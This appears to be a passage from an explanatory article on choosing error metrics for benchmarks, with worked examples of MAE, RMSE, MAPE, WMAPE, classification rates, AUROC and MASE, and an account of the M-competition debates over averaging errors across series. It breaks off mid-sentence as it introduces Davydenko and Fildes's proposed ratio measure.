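# Choosing error metrics for regression and classification benchmarks

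## How the common error measures work

An error metric is a formula that turns a model's predictions on a set of test cases into one number. A benchmark pairs a metric with a fixed test set, and researchers rank models by their scores on it. The common metrics differ between regression and classification. In regression, a model predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house. In classification, it chooses a category, and in the simplest version it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is spam.

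Each error metric reduces many errors to a single number and leaves out different information, so the same predictions can put a model first on one metric and last on another. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a study of forecasting models, reports four measures, arguing that a different measure can produce a different ranking and that authors who report only one seldom justify their choice.

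Habit seems to determine much of the choice of metric. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) compares four surveys of organisations and practitioners. In 1982 the mean squared error and its root (RMSE) led with 34%, against 15% for the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). By 1995 MAPE had 52%, and in 2007 it still had 44%. The surveys asked different people in different ways, so only the rough direction is meaningful. Botchkarev also describes a regression metric by how it measures the distance between a prediction and its actual value, whether it normalises that distance, and how it combines the distances over the data set. The four regression measures below differ only in these three choices.

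### Three models and their errors

Suppose a shop sells three products, and three models predict how many kilograms of each it will sell in a week.

| Actual value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 110 | 100 | 102 |
| 1000 | 1010 | 1050 | 1020 |

The error is the actual value minus the prediction. Some forecasters subtract the actual value from the prediction instead, as *Error measures*, a textbook chapter, does. The choice matters for bias, but not for any measure that drops the sign. Model A misses by 5, 10 and 10 kilograms, model B by 0, 0 and 50, and model C by 1, 2 and 20. All the misses are overestimates.

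The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these misses. With $y_i$ for an actual value, $\hat{y}_i$ for its prediction and $n$ for the number of cases,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

MAE takes the absolute value of each error before summing, because otherwise errors of +2 and −2 would cancel to a perfect score. Model C has the lowest MAE at 23/3 = 7.67 kilograms, followed by model A at 25/3 = 8.33 and model B at 50/3 = 16.67.

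The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which brings the result back to kilograms:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(y_1 - \hat{y}_1)^2 + (y_2 - \hat{y}_2)^2 + \dots + (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2}{n}}$$

Model A now ranks first, with a root mean squared error of √75 = 8.66, against 11.62 for C and 28.87 for B. The ranking changes because squaring gives large misses more weight. C's 20-kilogram miss on the largest product adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while A's three misses together add 225. B's one miss adds 2,500.

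RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same errors. The two are equal when every error has the same size, and RMSE reaches its maximum, √n times MAE, when one case holds all the error. Model B reaches this maximum, with an RMSE of 28.87, which is √3 times its MAE of 16.67. Model A, whose errors are nearly even, has a ratio of 1.04. A reader can therefore use the ratio to judge roughly how concentrated the errors are without seeing the individual predictions. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on California house prices and got an MAE of 0.33 and an RMSE of 0.51 in the data's units. They attribute the gap to a few very expensive houses.

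Whether A or C is the better model depends on whether one miss of 20 is worse than two misses of 10. If unsold stock costs the same per kilogram however much there is, the single large miss is no worse, and MAE fits. If a big miss empties the shelves or overflows the cold store, it is worse, and RMSE is closer. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend RMSE where large deviations are dangerous failures and MAE where they are rare oddities that should not dominate the result. Statisticians have long argued about this without settling it. Botchkarev recounts that Willmott and Matsuura argued against using RMSE as an error measure at all in 2005, and that Chai and Draxler disputed this, at least in part, in 2014. When the outcome is uncertain, the best forecast is the mean of the possible values under RMSE and the median under MAE, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann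 and Bergmeir, 2022) explains.

### Percentage errors

A miss of 10 kilograms is a disaster on a product that sells 10 and a rounding error on one that sells 1,000. MAPE allows for this by dividing each error by its own actual value before averaging:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|}$$

Model A's errors become 50%, 10% and 1%, which average 20.33%. Model C's become 10%, 2% and 2%, which average 4.67%. Model B's become 0%, 0% and 5%, which average 1.67%, so Model B ranks first on MAPE after coming last by a wide margin on both MAE and RMSE.

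*Error measures* describes MAPE as a weighted sum of the absolute errors, in which each weight is the reciprocal of the actual value. In the example, one kilogram of error on the smallest product counts a hundred times as much as one kilogram on the largest. Small actual values can therefore dominate the average. Liu and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul with an average error of about 14.6 bicycles and a MAPE of 16.6%. An error of 14 bicycles is a small percentage of the rentals in a busy hour, so the quiet hours push the MAPE up.

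MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero. If the shop stocks a fourth product and sells none of it, calculating that product's percentage error requires dividing by zero. This is not a rare problem. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show it on monthly stock returns for the Walt Disney Corporation and monthly sales of a lubricant, both of which contain exact zeros. Some forecasting software skips the zero cases, so predicting 1,000 sales of a product that sold nothing is penalized no more than predicting 100, though the two would lead to very different orders. The symmetric MAPE instead divides by the average of the prediction and the actual value. This avoids dividing by zero unless both are zero, but when the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast has an error of 200%.

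MAPE also treats over- and underestimates unevenly. A prediction of 10 for an actual 8 gives 25%, while a prediction of 8 for an actual 10 gives 20%. A prediction of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. A model that predicts zero for everything scores 100%, which is better than some real models score on data with small values.

### WMAPE

The weighted mean absolute percentage error (WMAPE, which many papers write as WAPE) adds up the errors first and divides once:

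$$\text{WMAPE} = \frac{\sum_{i} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\sum_{i} |y_i|}$$

The three actual values sum to 1,110 kilograms. Model C's absolute errors sum to 23 kilograms, so its WMAPE is 23/1,110 = 2.07%. Model A's WMAPE is 2.25% and model B's is 4.50%.

| | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | WMAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 8.33 | 8.66 | 20.33% | 2.25% |
| Model B | 16.67 | 28.87 | 1.67% | 4.50% |
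| Model C | 7.67 | 11.62 | 4.67% | 2.07% |

The word "weighted" in the name refers to something the formula does not show at first sight. Multiply and divide each term of the upper sum by its own actual value, and the ratio becomes

$$\text{WMAPE} = \sum_{i} \frac{|y_i|}{\sum_{j} |y_j|} \times \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|}$$

The first factor is the product's share of total sales, and the second is its percentage error, as in MAPE. The shares add up to one, so the MAD/Mean ratio is a weighted average of the percentage errors. Kolassa and Schütz (2007) made this interpretation explicit in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* and recommended the ratio over MAPE, partly because it still works when some values are zero or close to it.

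In the example, the shares are 0.9%, 9.0% and 90.1%. Model C's percentage errors of 10%, 2% and 2% contribute 0.09, 0.18 and 1.80 percentage points, which add up to a WMAPE of 2.07%. MAPE instead gives each percentage error a weight of one third. Model B's two perfect predictions carry two thirds of the weight under MAPE but about a tenth under WMAPE, which is why B drops from first to last.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) applies the same reasoning outside forecasting. The benchmark compares language models' quality scores for scientific papers with reference scores. Its designers rejected plain MAPE because papers with low true scores would dominate it, and adopted WAPE for one of their two scoring schemes. They convert the percentage into a letter grade, with an A below 5%, a B from 5 to 10% and a C from 10 to 20%. The grade depends on the test papers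 as well as on the model. An average error of 0.6 points gets a C (12%) if the true scores average 5, and a B (7.5%) if they average 8.

### What a change of units does

Recording the same sales in grams multiplies every actual value and prediction by 1,000. Model C's MAE rises from 7.67 to 7,667, and model A's RMSE from 8.66 to about 8,660. MAPE and WMAPE don't change, because the factor of 1,000 cancels between numerator and denominator. MAE and RMSE are therefore scale-dependent, while MAPE and WMAPE are scale-independent. The models' rankings stay the same under MAE and RMSE too, because every model's error grows by the same factor.

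Scale-dependent figures mean little on their own. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if a product sells about 2,000 a month and poor if it sells 30.

A worse problem appears when the units change for only part of the data. Suppose the shop records the third product in tonnes. Its actual value becomes 1, and the predictions become 1.01, 1.05 and 1.02. The forecasts are as good or bad as before, but model B now has the lowest MAE, at 0.017 against 1.01 for C and 5.00 for A. It also has the lowest RMSE and the lowest WMAPE, which is 0.05% against 2.7% for C and 13.5% for A. Only MAPE is unchanged. WMAPE is scale-independent only when all the values are rescaled by the same factor, because that factor then cancels.

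A benchmark that adds errors in electricity prices to errors in solar output, or errors in match sales to errors in refrigerator sales, combines numbers on different scales. This is the same mistake as adding kilograms to tonnes without converting, but it is easier to overlook.

Percentage errors are scale-independent only when converting units means multiplying by a constant. If the forecast is 15 °C and the actual temperature is 10 °C, the percentage error is 50%. In Fahrenheit, the forecast is 59 °F and the actual temperature is 50 °F, so the error is 18%. Percentage errors are meaningful only on a scale where zero means none of the quantity, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, and zero does not mean that in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

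### Why WMAPE and MAE agree on a pooled test set

In the results table the MAE and WMAPE columns put the models in the same order, and this is no coincidence. Divide the top and the bottom of the WMAPE formula by the number of cases. The top becomes MAE, and the bottom becomes the mean absolute actual value, $\overline{|y|}$:

$$\text{WMAPE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} |y_i|} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\overline{|y|}}$$

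The mean actual value in the example is 370 kilograms, so C's MAE of 7.67 becomes 7.67/370, or 2.07%. The mean doesn't depend on the predictions, so every model's MAE is divided by the same 370. This preserves both the models' ranking and the proportional gaps between their errors. A's error is 8.7% larger than C's on either measure.

A table that reports both WMAPE and MAE therefore ranks the models the same way in both columns. *ReasonCast* (2026), a system that forecasts product demand, uses WMAPE as its primary metric and MAE as a complement, and computes both over the same daily observations. MAE adds the size of the typical error in units, but it gives no independent evidence about which model is better, so a reader who sees one model leading on both should count that as one win. For the same reason, the ReasonCast team would have chosen the same versions of its baseline models if it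 had used MAE instead of WMAPE on the validation data.

MAE and WMAPE are guaranteed to rank models the same way only if all the models are scored on the same cases, because a model that skips the hard days has a different sum of actual values in its WMAPE denominator. The comparison must also stay within one pool of cases. MAE can be higher in a holiday week than in an ordinary week while WMAPE is lower, because people bought more.

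### When the average runs over series

Most forecasting benchmarks contain many time series, such as the daily sales of each product. One way to compute WMAPE on them is to pool all the observations into a single pair of sums, as above. The other is to compute WMAPE for each series and average the results. The two methods can give very different values.

Suppose the table's actual values are daily sales, the shop sells the same amount of each product every day for a week, and each model repeats its prediction each day. The pooled WMAPE stays at 2.25% for A, 4.50% for B and 2.07% for C. The series-level WMAPE values are 50%, 10% and 1% for A, 0%, 0% and 5% for B, and 10%, 2% and 2% for C. Their averages are 20.33%, 1.67% and 4.67%, the same as the MAPE figures, so B has the lowest error on this measure.

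The algebra shows where the tie to MAE breaks. With $S$ series, and with $\text{MAE}_s$ and $\overline{|y|}_s$ for the error and the mean actual value of series $s$,

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{WMAPE}_s = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\text{MAE}_s}{\overline{|y|}_s}$$

Each series now has its own denominator, so no single number can be factored out of the sum. Within a series, a day's weight is still proportional to its sales. Across series, every product has equal weight, so a kilogram of error on a slow seller raises the average more than a kilogram on a fast one. In real data, where sales vary from day to day, the averaged figure will not match MAPE exactly as it does here, but it also favours small series.

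Both versions are valid. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, explains that the average over series describes a typical series, while the pooled figure describes error against total volume, and it calls for both. Most of the confusion comes from the names. Hewamalage and colleagues define WAPE for a single series, to be averaged or otherwise summarised afterwards, and list the pooled version separately as "normalised deviation". The ReasonCast formula is pooled but is called WMAPE. To tell which version a paper used, a reader has to check whether the sums in its formula run over one series or all of them.

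Averaging relative errors over series solves the problem of mixed units, because each product's units cancel before the products are combined. Benchmarks with mixed quantities therefore need something like it. *EnergyBench* (2026) scores day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, with targets as different as solar power and prices. It divides each model's error on a series by the error of a simple baseline forecast on the same days, then combines the series with equal weight. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is similar but divides by a naive forecast's error on the training data. The claim that MAE and WMAPE rank models alike does not apply to scores that scale each series separately.

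A benchmark must also combine the errors from different series, and the EnergyBench website lets visitors choose the mean, the median or the geometric mean. For the shop's series-level figures, the median gives A 10%, B 0% and C 2%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, gives A 7.9%, C 3.4% and B exactly 0%. A single series with zero error makes the geometric mean zero, however large the other errors are, a weakness that Hewamalage and colleagues also describe. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* warns that a single degenerate series can determine the result of a benchmark built on plain means, and mainly compares models by their average rank across series instead.

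### Yes-or-no predictions

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, with no distance from the true value to measure. A test for a disease, for example, can be right or wrong about a sick person or a healthy one. Suppose the disease affects 100 people in a group of 10,000, and the test flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 healthy people.

| | Has the disease | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
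| Test answers yes | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
| Test answers no | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

In this example, a test on 10,000 cases gives 90 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 495 false positives (FP) and 9,405 true negatives (TN). Accuracy, the share of all cases the test classifies correctly, is 9,495/10,000, or 94.95%. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity and engineers often call recall, is the share of real positives that the test flags, TP/(TP + FN), or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags, FP/(FP + TN), or 5%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which is 95% here. Precision is the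 share of flagged cases that are real positives, TP/(TP + FP), which is 90/585, or 15.4%. Prevalence, the share of all cases that are real positives, is 1%.

A rule that always answers "no" gets the 9,900 healthy people right and the 100 ill people wrong, so its accuracy is 99%. That is four percentage points higher than the real test's accuracy, even though the rule finds none of the ill people and has a true positive rate of zero. Google's Machine Learning Crash Course uses this case to warn against using accuracy on imbalanced data.

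Accuracy behaves this way because it is an average of two rates with prevalence as the weight. Writing $p$ for prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \text{TPR} \times p + (1 - \text{FPR}) \times (1 - p)$$

At 1% prevalence, healthy patients account for 99% of the weight in accuracy. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) illustrates this with an exercise test for coronary disease. In a study of 350 patients, 227 of them ill, the test caught 60% of the ill and cleared 91% of the healthy, for an accuracy of 71%. The researchers set that mix of ill and healthy when they recruited patients, so Grunau and Linn recompute the figures for patients with a low, medium or high prior chance of the disease. The precision column is calculated from their counts, and the last column is the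 score for always answering "no".

| Prevalence | Accuracy of the test | Precision of the test | Accuracy of always "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 89.4% | 26% | 95% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 87% | 50% |
| 90% | 63.1% | 98% | 10% |

The test is the same in every row, but as the disease becomes more common, its accuracy falls and its precision rises. Accuracy falls because the test is correct less often for ill people than for healthy people.

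### Precision from the other rates

In a diagnostic test, precision is the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. People often mistake the true positive rate for precision. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* opens with an example of this mistake in prostate cancer screening. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive. This doesn't mean that a positive result almost certainly indicates cancer, though that conclusion seems natural, because the 86% is a share of the patients with cancer, not of those who test positive.

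Getting from one to the other takes only a count. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ are ill, and the test flags $\text{TPR} \times pN$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ are healthy, and the test flags $\text{FPR} \times (1-p)N$ of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by both together, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times p}{\text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)}$$

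This is Bayes' theorem applied to a test. With the rates from the table above, it gives a precision of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495) = 15.4%, which matches the direct count. If the true positive rate stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision rises to 66.7% at a prevalence of 10% and falls to 1.8% at a prevalence of 0.1%, where more than 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

The formula is simpler when written with odds. The odds that a flagged case is real equal the odds before the test, $p/(1-p)$, times the ratio TPR/FPR. For the example test the ratio is 18, so a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. Even with a high true positive rate, a flag changes the odds little if the false positive rate is also high. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* discusses a test cut-off with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. The ratio is 0.98/(1 − 0.16), or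 about 1.17, so a positive result raises a 10% chance of disease to only 11.5%.

All of this assumes that the true and false positive rates stay fixed while prevalence changes. According to the same primer, they can be treated as stable for practical purposes, though study design and differences between populations can shift them. For example, a disease that is common in a clinic may also be more advanced there, and so easier to detect.

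### The ROC curve and AUROC

Many classifiers produce a score, which counts as a "yes" if it is above a chosen threshold. Each rate described so far is calculated at a single threshold. With a lower threshold, the model correctly identifies more positives but also produces more false alarms.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. For example, a model might give three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five real negatives scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The curve starts at a threshold above every score, where the model flags nothing and both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold past one case at a time traces the rest of the curve.

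| Threshold just below | Case now flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | negative | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | positive | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | negative | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.4 | positive | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | negatives | 1 | 3/5, 4/5, 1 |

Each positive moves the curve up by a third, and each negative moves it right by a fifth. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.8, the total area of five strips, each a fifth wide, with heights 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1.

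The height of each strip is the share of positives that score above that strip's negative. Adding up the strips is therefore the same as comparing every positive with every negative and finding how often the positive scores higher. The positive at 0.9 scores above all five negatives, the one at 0.7 above four and the one at 0.4 above three, which makes 12 of the 15 pairs, or 0.8 again. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. The always-"no" rule has 99% accuracy, but it in effect gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

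AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all eight scores leaves it at 0.8, although a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nobody. AUROC therefore can't be used to check whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance, or to choose a threshold. Quite different curves can also have the same area. Suppose a second model ranks two of the three positives above all five negatives and the third above only two. It ranks 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, which also gives 0.8. The second model finds two positives without any false alarms, while the first finds one.

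The ROC curve also does not depend on prevalence. Replacing each of the five negatives with ten copies of itself leaves the curve unchanged, because both of its axes are shares within one class. But the first model's precision at a threshold of 0.6 drops from 67% to 17%, because it now flags two positives and ten negatives instead of two positives and one negative.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern in real records of a bank's marketing campaign where few customers said yes. Their model reached an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.92, but its AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against true positive rate, was 0.59.

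## The 1982 forecasting competition and its largest series

Forecasters argued about who had won the M-competition, and from that argument they learned what happens when a benchmark adds up errors on different scales. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published the competition in 1982, comparing forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. The series were yearly, quarterly or monthly, and covered companies, industries, national economies and populations. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count the M-competition as the first real forecasting competition, because participants submitted their own forecasts, whereas in earlier studies the researchers had run every method themselves.

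The contest covered 15 methods and nine variations of them, according to the organisers' web page, MOFC's *M1 competition*. Two of its main conclusions were that complex methods don't necessarily forecast better than simple ones and that the ranking of the methods changes with the accuracy measure. The main measure was MAPE, but the organisers also published mean squared errors, and the argument began with these.

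Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, declared a Bayesian forecasting method the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that the statistician Chris Chatfield reexamined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and Loss Functions*, also concluded that good squared-error results in the competition came solely from a small number of series, because of their scale.

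Zellner also argued on principle that researchers should judge forecasts by the same loss function they used to fit the model, so a model fitted by least squares should be judged by squared error. Fildes and Makridakis replied that one forecast usually serves many purposes, so matching is impractical, and that there was little evidence it would change which methods did best. Even if Zellner was right, his argument supports squared error only within each series, and gives no reason to add the squared errors of a series in dollars to those of a series in tonnes. Chatfield made this distinction in a commentary that accompanies Armstrong and Collopy's reply to their critics, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). He thought mean squared error perfectly reasonable for a single series, but wrote that averaging the raw values across series "can be disastrous",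 and that readers should disregard the competition's squared-error results.

### One series against a thousand

Suppose that in a simplified competition, two methods forecast 1,000 series that each have an actual value of 100 and one series that has an actual value of 1,000,000.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on each of the 1,000 small series | 5 | 10 |
| Error on the large series | 50,000 | 45,000 |
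| Pooled MAE | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Pooled RMSE | 1,580 | 1,422 |
| MAPE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Method A's error is half of Method B's on 1,000 small series and slightly larger on one large series. The two methods tie on MAE because A's absolute errors sum to 5,000 on the small series and 50,000 on the large one, while B's sum to 10,000 and 45,000. B has a clearly lower RMSE because the large series adds 2.5 billion to A's sum of squares and 2.025 billion to B's, while the small series add only 25,000 and 100,000. B could miss every small series by 689, nearly seven times the actual value, and still have the lower RMSE. MAPE gives each series the same weight, so A's MAPE is half of B's.

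Changing the units of one series can reverse the ranking, as it did when the shop recorded one product in tonnes. When the large series is measured in thousands, A's RMSE is 5.2 and B's is 10.1.

B's victory could still be meaningful in some settings. If all 1,001 series were one company's sales in dollars, and each dollar of error cost the same, the large series would deserve its weight and the tie on MAE would be the right answer. The M-competition's series had no such common unit. Squaring is also only part of the problem. In another of the 1992 commentaries, Stephen Taylor points out that finance researchers usually take logarithms of prices before computing RMSE, which removes the differences in scale. In the example, A's errors in logarithms would be about 0.05 on every series, including the large one.

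### Do the rankings repeat?

Armstrong and Collopy wanted to know how much a ranking of forecasting methods depends on which series are in the test. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition and divided each set into five subsamples with a similar mix of subjects. Each annual subsample had 18 series and each quarterly one had about 20. They ranked the methods on every subsample by each of six error measures, using 11 methods for the annual data and 13 for the quarterly data.

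If an error measure is reliable, a method that does well on one subsample should do well on the others. For every pair of subsamples, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the methods, which is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did this for forecasts one and six years ahead and one and eight quarters ahead, and averaged the correlations.

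Two of the six measures were RMSE and MAPE. A third, the MdAPE, takes the median of the percentage errors instead of the mean. Percent Better is the share of forecasts on which a method beats the naive forecast, which economists call a random walk. The last two use the relative absolute error (RAE), which divides a method's error by the naive forecast's error for the same period. If the actual value is 115, the method predicted 120 and the naive forecast was 105, the RAE is 5/10, or 0.5. The GMRAE is the geometric mean of these ratios over the series, and the MdRAE is their median.

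| Measure | Average correlation between subsamples | Series needed for equal reliability | Correlation with the consensus ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 |

Under RMSE, a method's rank on one set of series was, on average, a poor guide to its rank on another. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, the correlation between ranks was slightly negative, at −0.13. But for annual forecasts six years ahead, it was 0.54 under RMSE and 0.30 under MAPE.

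The third column gives the number of series each measure would need to match the statistical significance that Percent Better achieved with 18. These numbers are rough because they use only the forecasts one year ahead and because of how the formula behind them, $z = r\sqrt{N-1}$, was applied. $N$ normally counts the things being ranked, here the 11 methods, but Armstrong and Collopy entered the number of series. The order of the measures is probably more reliable than the gap between 49 and 170.

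A measure can also give repeatable rankings and still miss something important. Percent Better ignores the size of the errors, so a method that narrowly beats the naive forecast nine times and has a huge error once scores 90%. To check for this, Armstrong and Collopy averaged the rankings from all six measures on the full sample and correlated each measure's ranking with that consensus. The last column shows these correlations, and Percent Better does little better than RMSE. Dennis Ahlburg, another commentator, would have put less weight on this test because it counts against measures meant to capture something different from the others.

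Rankings from different error measures agreed more closely when there were more series. The average correlation between the rankings from two measures was 0.34 on 18 annual series and 0.68 on all 90. For RMSE and MdRAE, the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.79. Much of the disagreement between measures on a small benchmark therefore seems to be noise from the selection of series. Some disagreement remains even with 90 series, where the rankings from RMSE and MAPE have a correlation of only 0.51.

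Armstrong and Collopy concluded that nobody should use RMSE to generalise about accuracy across series. They recommended the MdRAE for choosing between methods on a few series and the MdAPE on many. But of the six measures, they rated only RMSE "good" for its relationship to decisions, since it gives the size of the error in terms a manager can use. For example, a company with too much stock loses money in proportion to the dollar value of the excess, which a percentage error doesn't show. They rated RMSE "poor" on reliability and on protection against outliers. They limited their conclusions to comparisons over many series. For a single series, they thought the choice of measure should depend on the decision the forecast is used for.

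Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, two more commentators, rejected the search for a best measure and wanted researchers to study the whole joint distribution of forecasts and actual values. Armstrong and Collopy answered that a richer set of measures lets people pick the ones that confirm what they already believe. They said this had happened in the debate over the M-competition, where the researchers who ran it had used different measures to support their positions. They recommended choosing and justifying a measure before seeing the results.

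### The symmetric MAPE and the M3-competition

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results of a third competition, the M3, in 2000. Its measures included the MdRAE, the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) and the median version of the sMAPE, along with rankings of the methods and a count of how often each beat a benchmark. None of these changes when someone records a series in different units. The sMAPE divides each error by the average of the actual value and the prediction:

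$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{(y_i + \hat{y}_i)/2}$$

The sMAPE is called symmetric because swapping the actual value and the prediction doesn't change it. A prediction of 10 for an actual value of 8 and a prediction of 8 for an actual value of 10 both give 22.2%, whereas MAPE gives 25% and 20%. But in a benchmark the actual value is fixed, and sMAPE penalizes a low prediction slightly more than a high one that misses by the same amount. For an actual value of 100, a prediction of 90 gives 10.5% and a prediction of 110 gives 9.5%.

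The formula behaves worse with negative numbers. If the actual value is 1 and the prediction is −3, the absolute error is 4 and the divisor is −1, so the percentage error is −400%, and a bad forecast lowers the average error. A common fix is to use the absolute values of both numbers in the divisor, which limits the error to 200%.

### Dividing by the naive forecast's past error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed a different approach in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and recommended against every measure used in the M- and M3-competitions. They tested four simple forecasting methods on three real series: Disney stock returns, lubricant sales, and series N0472 from the M3-competition. The first two contain zeros, which rule out MAPE. N0472 is an ordinary series, but some of its consecutive observations are equal. When a value repeats, the naive forecast for that period is exactly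 right, so the RAE divides by zero. If the method under test is also exactly right, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. Relative errors, percentage errors and the sMAPE each failed on at least one of the three series.

Their alternative, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides by an average over the series' whole history. With training values $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the scale of a series is the average size of the change from one period to the next, which is also the MAE of the naive forecast on the training data. MASE is the mean of the absolute errors on the $h$ test periods, divided by that scale:

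$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Suppose a training series is 10, 14, 12, 16. It changes by 4, 2 and 4, an average of 3.33, so a forecast that misses by 5 has a scaled error of 5/3.33 = 1.5. The divisor is zero only if the series never changes during training. A benchmark averages the scaled errors over its series.

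In the example with a thousand small series, suppose the naive forecast's past error averaged 10 on each small series and 50,000 on the large one. Method A's scaled error is then 0.5 on each small series and 1.0 on the large one, and method B's is 1.0 on each small series and 0.9 on the large one. MASE averages these errors over all 1,001 series with equal weight, so A's MASE is 0.50 and B's is 1.00.

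A method with a MASE above 1 could still be far better than a naive forecast over the same test period. A MASE of 2 means that the method's errors were about twice the size of the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training data, but the test may require forecasts 18 months ahead, which are much harder.

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defended MASE on statistical grounds. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to check whether two forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance, needs errors with a finite mean and variance. Franses argued that percentage and relative errors can break this condition because their divisors can come very close to zero. He simulated 1,000 forecasts from each of two models and repeated this 10,000 times. The test statistic followed the expected normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but not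 for the sMAPE, MAPE or relative errors. This supports MASE over percentage errors, but only within one series, where the test gives the same answer for MASE and MAE because MASE is MAE divided by a constant.

### The objections to MASE

The serious disagreement is about averaging over series. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, objected that MASE favours the reference forecast. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the naive forecast. If the method is the reference instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, the mean is again 1.25, and the naive forecast looks 25% worse. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever forecast is the reference.

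Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the average is for. If the naive forecast misses by 10 units on both series, the method misses by 5 and 20, for a total error of 25 units against the naive forecast's 20. MASE correctly reflects this larger total. The geometric mean measures the typical proportional improvement, so halving one error and doubling another cancel out.

Their second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a series that barely moves during training has a tiny divisor, so its scaled errors can be enormous. Suppose a method has a MASE of 0.5 on 99 series. On the hundredth, the average past change was 0.1 and the method misses by 5, for a scaled error of 50. The overall MASE is then 0.995, so the method appears about as accurate as the reference even though it halved the error on 99 of the 100 series. MASE can therefore depend on the flattest series, much as pooled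 RMSE can depend on the largest. Davydenko and Fildes found extreme scaled errors in 412 series of sales data from a consumer goods manufacturer, and they warn that trimming these errors introduces bias because the distribution is so skewed.

They propose calculating a ratio of MAEs for each series, $r_i = \text{MAE}_i^{A}/\text{MAE}_i^{B}$, with method B as the reference, and combining the ratios with a geometric mean weighted by the number of forecasts $n_i$ in each series:

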